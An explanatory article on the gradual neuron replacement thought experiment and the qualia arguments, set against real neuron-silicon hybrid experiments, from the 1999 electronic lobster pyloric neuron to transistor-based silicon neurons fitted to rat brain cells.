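# Neuron-silicon hybrids as real cases of gradual neuron replacement

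## The neuron replacement argument and what a real version would need

Gradual neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces the neurons in a living human brain, a few at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job, until no living neurons remain. The person talks and acts as before throughout the process. Philosophers disagree about whether that person would still be conscious at the end and, if not, what would have happened to their consciousness during the replacement.

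The scenario bears on what consciousness depends on. Substrate independence is the view that it depends on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the material. Biological naturalism is the family of views on which it depends on properties of living or biological systems. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gave the scenario the form that most philosophers now discuss, and used it to defend substrate independence. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.)

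Laboratories now build biohybrid circuits, in which living neurons and electronic parts exchange signals. Surgeons also fit neural prostheses, which take over or support a function of nervous tissue. None of these systems replaces a brain. The argument has demanding requirements, and they determine how far any of these systems is a real, partial case of the thought experiment.

### How a neuron works

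A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out its own. Its membrane holds a voltage, about −70 millivolts at rest in a typical cell, because ions (charged atoms) such as sodium and potassium are at different concentrations inside and outside. Inputs open channels in the membrane, ions flow through, and the voltage rises or falls. If the combined effect of many inputs pushes the voltage past a threshold, more channels open in a chain reaction and produce a spike, a jump in voltage that reverses within a millisecond or two. The spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, to the synapses, its junctions with other cells. At a chemical synapse, the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a substance that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell. At an electrical synapse, current passes directly between cells. Some neurons, including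 most of those in the retina, hardly spike and release transmitter in proportion to their voltage. Slower chemicals such as dopamine spread through whole regions and change how the cells there respond, and synapses grow stronger or weaker with use.

### Earlier versions

The roboticist Hans Moravec described most of the scenario in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He imagined a patient lying awake beside a computer while a surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the clump and runs fine wires to the clump's edges, so that the simulation gets the same inputs as the cells. The patient and surgeon check that the simulation is accurate. The surgeon then inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain and gives the patient a button. Pressing the button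 connects the simulation in place of the cells, and releasing it reconnects the cells. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon makes the simulation's connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next.

The idea of gradual neuron replacement entered philosophy through a debate about meaning. John Searle had argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a machine would also need the "causal powers" of a brain. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, replied that on Searle's view, if chips with the same input-output function replaced your brain cells one by one, you would keep talking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He found this consequence astonishing and offered it as a reason to doubt Searle. Savitt in 1982 and Cuda in 1985 worked with similar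 cases, and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, names all three as the sources of the later argument.

A variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* is more explicit about the hardware. Surgeons place an artificial neuron, a "synron", beside a diseased one and wire it to the synapses on the diseased cell's body. When neighbouring cells stimulate the synron, a radio link alerts a remote operator, whose programmed response makes it release neurotransmitter from artificial vesicles, modelled on the small packets in which a real cell stores it. This release matters because the main output of most neurons is chemical, and a chip that emits only an electrical pulse has not yet produced it.

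Moravec (1989) retold the operation layer by layer in *After Life*, adapted from his book *Mind Children*. In this version, a display highlights every discrepancy between the simulated signals and the originals, and the surgeon tunes the program until the two nearly agree. When the simulation takes over, the old tissue still receives its inputs and reacts to them, but its output goes nowhere, and the surgeon then cuts it away. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, was not reassured, because he thought a patient might well fail to notice the loss of one small part, and each further loss would leave less of a mind to notice.

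Moravec wanted a way for the mind to leave the brain, and his story mostly assumed, without giving an argument, that experience would continue.

### The principle and its grain

Chalmers argues that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. A functional organisation consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, along with rules for the outputs. It does not depend on what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin could have the same organisation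 as you without having your experiences.

Grain is the level of detail at which the two systems have to agree. At a very coarse grain, a brain is just two hemispheres that influence each other, and many other things have that organisation. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser one might be too. He then stipulates that the silicon matches the neurons at that grain, so the thought experiment doesn't require anyone to build the chip or find out whether it works.

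Engineers do have to decide how closely a substitute must match a neuron, and there is no obvious level of detail at which to stop. A substitute might reproduce the behaviour of the whole animal, the timing of a neuron's spikes, the course of its membrane voltage, or its chemistry, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at the next. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, points out that psychedelics and anaesthetics change experience by changing brain chemistry. A prosthesis that accurately copied all the electrical signalling might therefore still miss part of the experience, if biochemical events belong to it. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, goes further and argues that the idea of a functionally equivalent silicon neuron does not withstand scrutiny.

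Suppose a patient has a few billion chips, each of which perfectly copies a neuron's spikes under normal conditions. An anaesthetist then gives a drug that works by binding to ion channels, which quiets the living cells while the chips keep firing. The patient's dispositions have changed, so the chips copied too little detail even by the behavioural standard. The designer can add a drug sensor, then perhaps a hormone sensor, and after enough additions the "functional" description contains a large part of the cell's chemistry. A biological naturalist may feel at that point that the argument is moving toward their view. Pylyshyn answered in 1980 that whatever level Searle says matters, one can simulate that level in the wrong kind of material too. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't help someone decide how detailed an actual device should be.

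The principle is also a claim about the actual world. Chalmers accepts that a silicon isomorph with no experience is intelligible, and perhaps logically or metaphysically possible. He denies that it is empirically possible, meaning that it could exist under the actual laws of nature. A universe without relativity is also intelligible, but that is no evidence against Einstein's theory. Chalmers presents his argument as one about plausibility. An opponent can always reject the conclusion, and the interesting question is what they must then accept.

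### Fading qualia

The argument is a reductio. It assumes the claim it aims to refute, that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience at all because its parts are silicon. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot. One can construct a series of cases between the person and Robot, each only slightly different from the last.

In the first case, a single chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers pick up the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the cell and convert them into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert the result back into the right electrical and chemical outputs. In the second case, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. The two chips can exchange signals over an ordinary digital link, so they need no converters between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only around its edge,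 and in the last case it plays no essential part anywhere. If glial cells, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, turn out to matter to the organisation, chips replace them as well. By stipulation, the functional organisation and the behaviour stay the same at every step.

The person at the start has rich experience and Robot has none, so experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappeared at a single step, replacing one neuron with a chip would eliminate an entire field of experience, and swapping the two back and forth would turn it on and off. One could even replace a single neuron in stages, so that a few molecules made the difference. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre because it would require a kind of brute discontinuity found in no known fundamental law. Weather and other nonlinear systems magnify small changes enormously, but they still pass through intermediate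 values.

The remaining possibility is that qualia fade gradually. Chalmers gives the name Joe to the system halfway through the replacement and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise, and says that his head is throbbing. If qualia fade, he actually experiences something like a tepid pink, a distant rumble and a mild twinge. He is wrong about nearly everything in his own experience and can never find out. Yet he is awake, attentive and reasonable, and all his cognitive mechanisms work, because he is functionally identical to the original person. In familiar cases of fading, the function fades too. A drowsy person, for example, does not go on judging that they are wide awake. People with blindness denial, who insist that they can see when they cannot, make errors about as large as Joe's, but their belief-forming processes,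 unlike his, are damaged.

Searle imagines a half-silicon patient who is silently aware of going blind while his voice reports seeing a red object. This case is dismissed briefly, on the ground that nothing in an unchanged organisation could support the patient's new belief that he is going blind.

Either rational beings can be massively mistaken about their present experience, or experience does not fade. Chalmers takes the second option and concludes that Robot was conscious all along. The case against sudden disappearance seems solid enough, since few people want a law of nature under which experience vanishes abruptly at some point during the replacement.

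[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "The case against sudden disappearance looks solid, since few people want a law of nature with a cliff in it."]

The case against fading depends on the premise that a rational and attentive person cannot be so wrong about their own experience. Some critics challenge this premise by doubting introspection, and others by arguing that consciousness has vague boundaries.

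### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument concerns the loss of experience, so it leaves open whether a silicon isomorph might have different experience, such as blue where the original person has red. Intermediate cases don't rule this out, because someone whose experience is halfway between red and blue need not be wrong about how vivid or varied it is. Chalmers therefore uses a second argument.

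The same series can be divided into steps of 10 percent. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to bridge, so at least one step must involve a difference that a single person would notice if they had both experiences. The two systems on either side of that step differ in at most a tenth of their make-up. In the thought experiment, the silicon circuit that distinguishes them is installed in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch that determines whether the neural circuit or the silicon one drives the rest of the brain. Both circuits can receive inputs the whole time, so that their states stay synchronized.

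The person looks at an apple while someone flips the switch repeatedly. If material makes a difference to experience, the person's experience of the apple alternates between red and blue. But the organisation is the same in both switch positions, so the person does not react or judge that anything has changed, even while paying full attention. Chalmers regards this as much harder to accept than Joe's predicament. The argument also works against absent qualia, with experience alternating between vivid and faint.

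He admits that the argument might not rule out a series of very slight colour shifts, since nobody would expect to notice them. It also might not rule out a difference due purely to speed, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than its surroundings cannot simply be swapped in.

Chalmers also says that someone could in principle perform the experiment, but that there is no point because the subject will report a constant red. A perfect match guarantees that report whatever the subject experiences, so the report's value as evidence is open to dispute.

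### Experience and survival

Replacement stories often mix the question of whether experience continues with the question of whether the same person survives. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats gradual replacement as one way people might leave their biological core behind, which naturally raises a worry about survival. The 1995 argument needs to address only whether experience continues. Moravec's stories show how the two questions can have different answers. Once the mind is a program, the owner can copy it into a second machine, and both copies might have experience, although they can hardly both be the original person.

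The dancing argument does involve identity at one point. If the switch exchanged half the brain, an opponent could say that each flip creates a new person, who naturally notices no change. Chalmers therefore keeps the exchanged part to about a tenth of the brain, though he thinks 20 or 25 percent might be tolerable. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of visual cortex, an experimenter could exchange that whole area and stay well below the limit.

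### Six conditions for a real version

A laboratory or clinical system resembles the thought experiment to the extent that it meets six conditions. Chalmers does not list them, but his argument uses each of them.

1. Removal. The experimenter takes out the living part or silences it. If the old neurons keep working beside the chip, a biological naturalist can credit any remaining experience to them. An electronic part that joins a healthy circuit is an addition.

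2. Match. The substitute has the same functional organisation as the part it replaces, at a stated grain. Without a match the invariance principle makes no prediction. Penrose suspects that the brain does something no computer can compute; if he is right, a computer-driven isomorph is impossible and the principle stands untested. Equally, a patient who loses some experience after receiving a crude substitute has refuted nobody.

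3. Two-way coupling. The substitute takes signals from the surrounding tissue and its output acts back on that tissue in real time, an arrangement that engineers call a closed loop. A stimulator that plays a fixed pattern into the brain supplies an input, and does not occupy a neuron's place in the network.

4. A graded series. Replacement proceeds by degrees towards the whole. Both sides expect a person with one chip among tens of billions of neurons to feel much as before, so a single small exchange cannot separate their views. The disagreement is about the middle and the far end.

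5. A central location. The part belongs to tissue on which experience depends. Nobody thinks that an artificial leg threatens consciousness, and a device at the outer edge of the senses may do no more than change what reaches the brain. This condition is awkward to apply, since scientists do not agree on which tissue qualifies.

6. A subject who can report. Joe's case has force because he makes sincere and reasonable claims about what he sees. A dish of neurons makes none, and an animal can show at most that it still discriminates one stimulus from another.

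The dancing argument adds the requirement that the experimenter be able to return control to the living circuit, quickly and more than once, while the subject is paying attention. Destroyed tissue can't be restored, so the neurons have to stay alive and lose only their influence. If they still receive inputs, they remain active, and a biological naturalist may wonder whether they still contribute some experience of their own. Chalmers allows a version that also cuts off the idle circuit's inputs. But an isolated circuit soon falls out of sync with the rest of the brain, and switching back to it could disturb the subject for reasons unrelated to silicon.

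## An electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit

In the spring of 1999, physicists and biologists at the University of California, San Diego disabled a neuron in a circuit from a lobster and connected an electronic neuron in its place. The electronic neuron and the remaining living cells then drove one another's activity. Few experiments follow the replacement story so literally, although this circuit controls only the stomach.

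### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. In the California spiny lobster, *Panulirus interruptus*, 14 neurons form the pyloric circuit, which makes the muscles around one stomach chamber squeeze and relax, moving shredded food into the digestive tract. The circuit is a central pattern generator, a network that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. It contains one anterior burster (AB) neuron, two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and eight pyloric (PY) neurons. The Bucher Lab's *The Homarus americanus STG Guide*, which covers the American lobster, shows two further pyloric cells, IC and VD.

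The rhythm has three phases, which *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes in the very similar circuit of the crab. The AB cell fires rapid groups of spikes, called bursts, with pauses between them. Electrical synapses make the two PD cells burst with it. Together, these three cells inhibit the LP and PY cells, which stay silent until the inhibition fades and then fire on the rebound, LP first and then PY. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory. Biologists had worked out the connections by recording from the cells and deleting them, so an experimenter who removed a cell knew which inputs the others would lose.

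### A model cell joins living ones

An artificial neuron needs some way to act on living cells. The dynamic clamp, a technique from the early 1990s, provides one. An electrode measures a living cell's voltage, a computer calculates the current that an imaginary synapse would pass at that voltage, and an electrode injects that current into the cell. The cycle repeats a thousand or more times a second. Renaud (2008) writes the current as

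$$I_{syn} = g_{syn}(V_{pre}) \cdot (V_{post} - V_{equi})$$

Here $V_{pre}$ is the voltage of the sending cell and $V_{post}$ is that of the receiving cell. The conductance $g_{syn}$ measures how far the synapse's channels open, and $V_{equi}$ is the voltage at which no current flows. The size of a spike's effect therefore depends on the receiving cell's voltage, as it would at a real synapse.

In 1992, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues at Brandeis University connected a computer model of the LP neuron to living cells of the lobster's pyloric circuit (*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*). They built the model from measurements of the ion channels in a crab's LP cell. A signal-processing board in a Macintosh solved the model's 10 to 15 differential equations in steps of 0.7 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the tissue. The model and a living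 PD neuron inhibited each other through artificial synapses. The experimenters adjusted the settings until the model fired at the same point in the cycle as the animal's own LP neuron.

That neuron was still alive and firing, so the model was an extra LP cell in an intact circuit. The experiment did show that the model and the living circuit influenced each other. When the team strengthened one of the model's currents, the model fired more spikes per burst, which delayed the next PD burst and lengthened the cycle. The board had only two inputs and two outputs, so it could support at most two living neurons and one model.

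Replacement came later in this line of work. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, credit the Le Masson group with hybrids in which a digital model replaced the LP neuron, a PD neuron or a PY neuron, and say that many aspects of the rhythm survived. Le Masson, Le Masson and Moulins (1995), in *From conductances to neural network properties*, named the approach the hybrid network method. Laflaquiere, Le Masson and colleagues (1997), in *Analog circuits emulating biological neurons in real-time experiments*, connected an analog circuit imitating a lobster neuron to living cells from the same ganglion.

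### The San Diego experiment

This French and American work came before the San Diego experiment, although a UCSD press release (1999) announced the experiment as the first time that artificial and biological neurons had functioned together in a network. The San Diego device was new in its simplicity. The team, led by the physicists Henry Abarbanel and Misha Rabinovich and the biologist Allen Selverston, spent $7.50 on parts from a Radio Shack store.

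Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, describe how they damaged the network by removing key neurons. The intact cells kept oscillating, but so irregularly that the muscles could not have used their signals. When the team connected the electronic neuron, its interaction with the living cells restored normal activity. In the press release, Abarbanel described this as creating and then curing lobster "epilepsy".

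*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000) reported the original result, but accounts differ on how much of the circuit the electronic neuron restored. According to the press release, the entire network returned to its normal state. Pinto and colleagues, who belonged largely to the same team, write that the electronic neuron replaced the AB cell in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons, which would make a hybrid of three cells. The abstract of *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (2000) mentions more than one electronic neuron rescuing patterns after key cells were removed, so the group may have tried several arrangements. The three-cell description is the safer one to rely on, and it still includes the removal of the circuit's pacemaker and an electronic substitute that exchanged signals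 in both directions with living neurons.

### Four equations for a cell

The electronic neuron is an analog circuit whose voltages obey a short set of equations, adapted from a model that Hindmarsh and Rose published in 1984. In the version that Pinto and colleagues give, they are:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay + bx^2 - cx^3 - dz + I$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e - fx^2 - y - gw$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \mu\,(-z + S(x + h))$$

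$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \nu\,(-kw + r(y + l))$$

The variable $x$ is the membrane voltage, the only variable that other cells respond to. The variable $y$ represents the fast currents through the membrane. When $x$ rises sharply, the term $-fx^2$ lowers $y$, which lowers $x$ and ends the spike. The variable $z$ represents a slow current. Its rate constant $\mu$ is 0.00215, so it barely changes during one spike but rises over a series of them. As $z$ rises, the term $-dz$ lowers the voltage until the burst stops. Then $z$ falls and the next burst can begin. The variable $w$ is even slower, with $\nu$ at 0.0009, and changes the length of the bursts. It represents processes such as the movement of calcium between stores inside the cell and the surrounding fluid. $I$ is a steady input current, which an experimenter can adjust to change the firing pattern, and the remaining letters are constants.

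The 1999 device used only the first three equations. In the later circuit, a single wire switches the fourth on or off, and switching it off is equivalent to setting $g$ to zero. The hardware consists of standard amplifiers and multipliers, with component tolerances of about 5 percent. The team chose analog parts partly because the variables change at such different speeds that digital computers of the time solved the equations slowly. An adjustable amplifier reshapes the output so that its spikes and pauses resemble those of the particular living cell connected to the circuit.

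A real neuron has hundreds of variables, but recordings showed why three or four were enough for the electronic one. The team isolated individual neurons and used the voltage trace alone to estimate how many independent quantities were needed to account for its course, which physicists call the number of active degrees of freedom. The estimate was between three and five. A cell has many channels of each kind, but they open and close together as the voltage changes, so a whole population of them behaves almost like one quantity. Detailed models of the same cells, which included all the channel types, also had few active degrees of freedom under normal operating conditions.

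Isolated cells from this circuit fire chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in their state grow until the firing pattern becomes unpredictable. The equations also reproduce this behavior. The regular rhythm comes from the coupling between cells, so the electronic neuron did not have to fire regularly on its own.

However, a simple periodic signal might have done much of what the electronic neuron did. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* reports that periodic pulses of negative current were enough to make a chaotic LP neuron fire regularly, so a restored rhythm is weak evidence that the substitute matched the lost cell in detail. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) searched through combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths in model networks of three neurons, looking for rhythms within the range recorded from 99 real lobsters. They argued that a network's output may be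 more tightly regulated than the properties of its parts. If quite different parts can produce the same normal rhythm, an experimenter cannot identify the parts from the rhythm alone. This tolerance has limits, so a substitute must still get some properties right. The 2025 modelling paper *Rhythmic circuit function* found that pyloric-type rhythms withstand changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own currents.

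### What the circuit left out

By Abarbanel and Selverston's own account, the device reproduces the electrical activity of the cell body. It has no branches, releases no neurotransmitter and cannot detect chemicals. The last limitation is serious. *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (2002) reports that the spiny lobster's pyloric rhythm depends on chemical signals from other ganglia, and that the network falls silent when an experimenter cuts the nerve that carries them, whereas an electronic neuron would keep bursting.

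The laboratory set-up partly hid this difference by removing most of the chemistry that the device lacks. For a follow-up experiment with the four-variable version, Pinto and colleagues removed the ganglion from the animal, pinned it in a dish of saline and cut that same nerve. They also blocked the chemical synapses onto the pacemaker group with the drug picrotoxin, and coupled the electronic neuron to one PD cell through an artificial electrical synapse. The two burst together with positive coupling and alternately with strong enough negative coupling, as two living neurons do under these conditions.

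Living neurons also rebuild themselves. A speaker in a National Academies Press volume points out that a neuron may last a lifetime, while every protein in its membrane wears out and is replaced within weeks. The lobster's neurons keep signalling throughout this turnover, which the electronic neuron's four equations don't model. This omission is irrelevant if the device only has to match burst timing. But a biological naturalist who thinks self-maintenance makes a system conscious would say the device lacks the property that matters.

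### A leech neuron with two variables

A group in Buenos Aires tried an even simpler device. Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003), in *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, chose a well-known connection in the leech's nervous system, from a sensory neuron that responds to pressure on the skin, the P cell, to a neuron called AP. Their model has two variables, the voltage $V$ and its rate of change $W$:

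$$V' = W, \qquad W' = V - W - V^3 + VW + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 V^2$$

The system rests until a large enough input sends it through one full spike, and the size of the spike hardly depends on the size of the input. Because $W$ is the slope of $V$, a researcher can fit the whole model to an ordinary voltage recording. A second circuit simulates the synapse. Each spike adds to a quantity that represents neurotransmitter, the quantity decays at an adjustable rate, and the current into the AP cell rises with it up to a maximum.

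In ten experiments, the team first stimulated the living P cell with brief pulses and recorded the AP cell's response. They then stimulated the device instead, which sent its output to the same AP cell. After they adjusted the decay rate and the strength of the synapse, the AP cell fired the same number of spikes at the same times in both conditions. When they shifted the AP cell's resting voltage, its responses to the living cell and to the device changed similarly.

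The experiment alternated between a neuron and its electronic stand-in while observing the same partner, which is a small-scale version of Chalmers's switch. The similarity is limited, though. The P cell only occasionally pushed its partner past the threshold, so there were few spikes to match, and the team tuned the device until they matched. The P cell also stayed in place, unstimulated, while the device worked. The AP cell's voltage affected only the size of the current it received, so it could not alter the device's own firing. That may be acceptable when replacing a sensory neuron, whose main job is to pass signals inward, but it would be inadequate for a cell in the middle of a network.

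### The other thirteen

According to the 1999 press release, the next step was to gradually replace each of the lobster's neurons with an electronic one and see whether the network still worked. That would have been a complete replacement series in a real nervous circuit, but nobody appears to have published one.

*A network of electronic neural oscillators*, published in 2005, describes something like the end point of gradual replacement, a network of three electronic Hindmarsh-Rose neurons with no living cells. The network produced realistic, synchronized bursts, and its builders compared its response to rhythmic injected currents with that of the living pyloric circuit. The work suggests that an all-electronic pyloric rhythm is feasible, but nobody reached this network by replacing living neurons one at a time, so it lacks the intermediate stages that the philosophical argument needs.

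Pablo Varona, a member of the San Diego team, has continued the hybrid experiments in Madrid, mostly with a single model neuron and a single living one. Amaducci, Reyes-Sanchez and colleagues released free software for such experiments in *RTHybrid* (2019) and tested it by coupling a model neuron in both directions to a living cell from a crab's pyloric circuit. Reyes Sánchez automated the coupling in *Automatic signal adaptation for real-time bidirectional interaction with the nervous system* (2023), so that the computer strengthens an artificial electrical synapse only until the two neurons fire together. The group has also connected living pattern generators to robots, according to the meeting abstract *Dynamical principles of functional neural sequences validated in hybrid robots* (Soëtard, Amaducci and colleagues, 2023). *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* (2025)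 analyses recordings from 11 spiny lobsters. That experiment used only living neurons, with a dynamic clamp altering the synapse from the LP cell to a PD cell and in some cases cancelling or reversing it.

A full substitute for the AB cell would need an electrode in every living neuron that the AB cell directly influences, possibly as many as eleven. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* notes that electrodes inside cells have limited hybrids of this kind to one or a few living neurons. The signals also need rescaling for each pair of neurons. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017) warn in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* that doing this by hand is slow and risks damaging tissue that survives only briefly in the dish.

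The researchers also had less reason than a philosopher would to keep replacing neurons. They wanted to learn what each cell and synapse contributes to a living circuit's rhythm, and one adjustable neuron among real ones is a good tool for that. They would learn little from a circuit with thirteen electronic neurons and one lobster cell that they could not learn from a simulation.

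## Silicon neurons and electronic synapses built to match living ones

The electronic neuron in the lobster circuit only had to burst at about the right moments, and four equations were enough for that. Many neurons in mammalian brains fire far less regularly, and the cells they connect to may depend on the timing of single spikes. Several groups have since tried to copy one such neuron, or one synapse, more closely. The same copy can score very well on one measure and badly on another.

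### Ion channels made from transistors

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed an analog circuit that imitates a rat neuron channel by channel. They had medical implants in mind. Certain brainstem neurons link the heart's rhythm to breathing, and losing this link through age or disease is a warning sign for heart failure. An implant that responded to the body's signals as those neurons do might restore the link.

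The circuit follows the standard account of how a neuron's voltage changes, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. In that account, each kind of ion channel passes a current

$$I = g\,m^a h^b\,(E - V)$$

Here $V$ is the membrane voltage, $E$ is the voltage at which the current stops, and $g$ is the conductance with every channel open. The gates $m$ and $h$ run from 0 (shut) to 1 (open), and the exponents $a$ and $b$ differ between channels. Each gate takes time to move to a level that depends on the voltage. During a spike, the sodium channel's $m$ gate opens almost at once, so sodium rushes in and $V$ rises. The sodium channel's $h$ gate then closes, potassium channels open, and $V$ falls.

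Transistors can imitate a gate because a pair of them, running on very small currents, has an output that rises along an S-shaped curve as the input voltage rises. A gate's level follows a similar curve. In the circuit, one stage makes a delayed copy of the membrane voltage, and the next stage turns this copy into a current:

$$I_\gamma = \frac{I_{g\gamma}}{2}\left[1 + \tanh \beta_\gamma (V_\gamma - V_{t\gamma})\right]$$

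The subscript $\gamma$ labels the gate. $V_\gamma$ is the delayed voltage, $V_{t\gamma}$ is the voltage at which the gate is half open, $\beta_\gamma$ is the steepness of the curve, and $I_{g\gamma}$ is the maximum current. For the sodium channel, the circuit subtracts the $h$ current from the $m$ current and outputs the difference only when it is positive, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley multiply the two gates. The currents from all the channels flow into a capacitor, and the voltage across it serves as the membrane voltage. The chip therefore needs no processor to solve equations, unlike the Macintosh board that ran the model lobster neuron in 1992.

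A standard transistor pair has a fixed steepness of about 14 per volt, but the steepness of living channels' gates varies. To allow for this variation, the team added the outputs of several pairs with different thresholds. Nine pairs were enough to trace the measured curve of one potassium channel almost exactly.

### Fitting the circuit to a cell

The living cells came from thin slices of rat brain. Some were pyramidal cells from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories. Others were respiratory neurons from the brainstem. The team attached a fine glass pipette to the cell body, injected current through it and recorded the voltage, while drugs blocked signals from neighbouring cells. Each cell received 60 ten-second patterns of current that mixed abrupt steps with chaotic fluctuations. Steps of different lengths elicit responses from both slow and fast ion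 channels, and the chaotic stretches make the cell's state depend less on its recent past.

A computer then searched for the parameter values that made the model's voltage follow the recorded voltage over a little less than one second. The search minimised

$$C = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left( \left[V(t_i) - x(t_i)\right]^2 + u(t_i)^2 \right)$$

where $V$ is the recorded voltage, $x$ is the model's voltage, and the sum runs over the $N$ time steps of the recording. The term $u$ is a temporary correction that pulls the model back towards the recording during the search, because small errors in such equations can grow quickly. The search also penalises $u$, so in a good fit it shrinks almost to nothing. When it stays large, the model's later predictions fail. After the fit, the team fixed the parameters and gave the model nothing except the injected current, so everything it got right from then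 on was a prediction.

The model of the hippocampal cell had six kinds of current and eight linked equations. The search found some realistic values without hand-tuning, such as a peak sodium current 6.2 times the potassium current, close to the ratio of 5.8 between the conductances in an earlier model of these cells. The search also constrained the thresholds and speeds of the gates well. It constrained the maximum currents less tightly, because a change in one could compensate for a change in another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder found a similar freedom in their model lobster networks. Matching a cell's voltage therefore does not guarantee that the model's channels match the cell's.

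### One recording, two scores

Abu-Hassan and colleagues report 94 to 97 percent agreement in membrane voltage across the protocols. They also score spike timing for individual tests, and those scores are much lower.

| Test | Agreement in voltage | Spike coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal cell, rest of the fitted recording | 94% | 29% |
| Hippocampal cell, another protocol | 95.5% | 43% |
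| Respiratory neuron, rest of the fitted recording | 95% | 71% |
| Respiratory neuron, another protocol | 94% | 56% |

The team calculated the voltage score by dividing the root-mean-square difference between the two voltages by the full voltage range and subtracting the result from one. The range corresponds to 145 millivolts in the living cell, so a score of 94 percent means a typical error of almost 9 millivolts. Spikes are so brief that most time steps fall between them. If a cell rests between spikes and fires ten times a second, with each spike 100 millivolts high and one millisecond long, a model that never fired would score about 93 percent. The real tests were harder than this, because the injected current also changed the voltage between spikes and the model had to follow those changes, but a model could still score high while misplacing many spikes.

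The spike coincidence factor ignores everything between spikes. In its usual form it is

$$\Gamma = \frac{N_{coinc} - \langle N_{coinc} \rangle}{\tfrac{1}{2}(N_{cell} + N_{model})} \cdot \frac{1}{k}$$

$N_{coinc}$ is the number of model spikes that fall within a few milliseconds of one of the cell's spikes, and $\langle N_{coinc} \rangle$ is the number expected to do so by chance. $N_{cell}$ and $N_{model}$ are the total numbers of spikes, and $k$ is a scaling factor that makes a perfect match equal 1. Because the score is corrected for chance, the raw share of matching spikes would be higher than 29 percent for a model that scores 29 percent. A spike that arrives slightly too late doesn't count as a match, even if its shape is perfect.

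Some of the shortfall is probably due to noise in the living neuron. Random fluctuations in its voltage shift its spikes, so it doesn't respond to the same current in exactly the same way twice. When the team fitted a simpler version of their equations to a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation, which has no such noise, the spike scores were 97 and 91 percent. The much lower scores against real cells must come from noise, from features of the cell that the equations leave out, or from both. It would be useful to score the cell against itself on two runs of the same protocol. A copy that matched that score would differ from the cell no more than the cell's own runs differ from each other, and no copy could be expected to do better.

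The timing score seems more important for replacement, because a hippocampal cell affects distant cells mainly through its spikes and much less through its voltage between spikes. Misplaced spikes may do no harm if those cells respond only to the average firing rate, but if they respond to precise timing, a substitute that scores 29 percent would send them a different signal.

These percentages also come from solving the circuit's equations on a computer. The team tested the physical chip separately, using a simpler version with sodium, potassium and leak currents. The fitting method recovered the chip's settings from 600 milliseconds of its output, to within 4 percent for the best-determined ones. So there is good evidence that the equations describe the chip, and fair evidence that they describe the cell. Nobody replaced the rat neuron in the slice with the chip. That would have required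 synapses and probably a second compartment, since natural inputs arrive on a neuron's branches, which have their own active channels. Power would not have been an obstacle, because the respiratory version uses 139 billionths of a watt while firing 240 times a second.

Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a looser standard in *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*. They compared an artificial neuron with neurons in awake macaques by the statistics of the intervals between spikes. They divided the standard deviation of the intervals by the mean, which gives a low number for a steady rhythm and a high one for erratic firing, and they also compared each interval with the next. Their device contains clusters of silver atoms that drift in silicon oxide, so its firing is naturally noisy. By changing the voltage, temperature or surrounding circuit,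 the team made the device fire irregularly like cells in a visual area, more regularly like cells in an area that plans reaching movements, or in bursts like premotor cells. Two neurons can have the same values for both statistics without ever firing at the same moment, so a device can pass this test while carrying none of the original cell's information.

### A synapse spread over three cities

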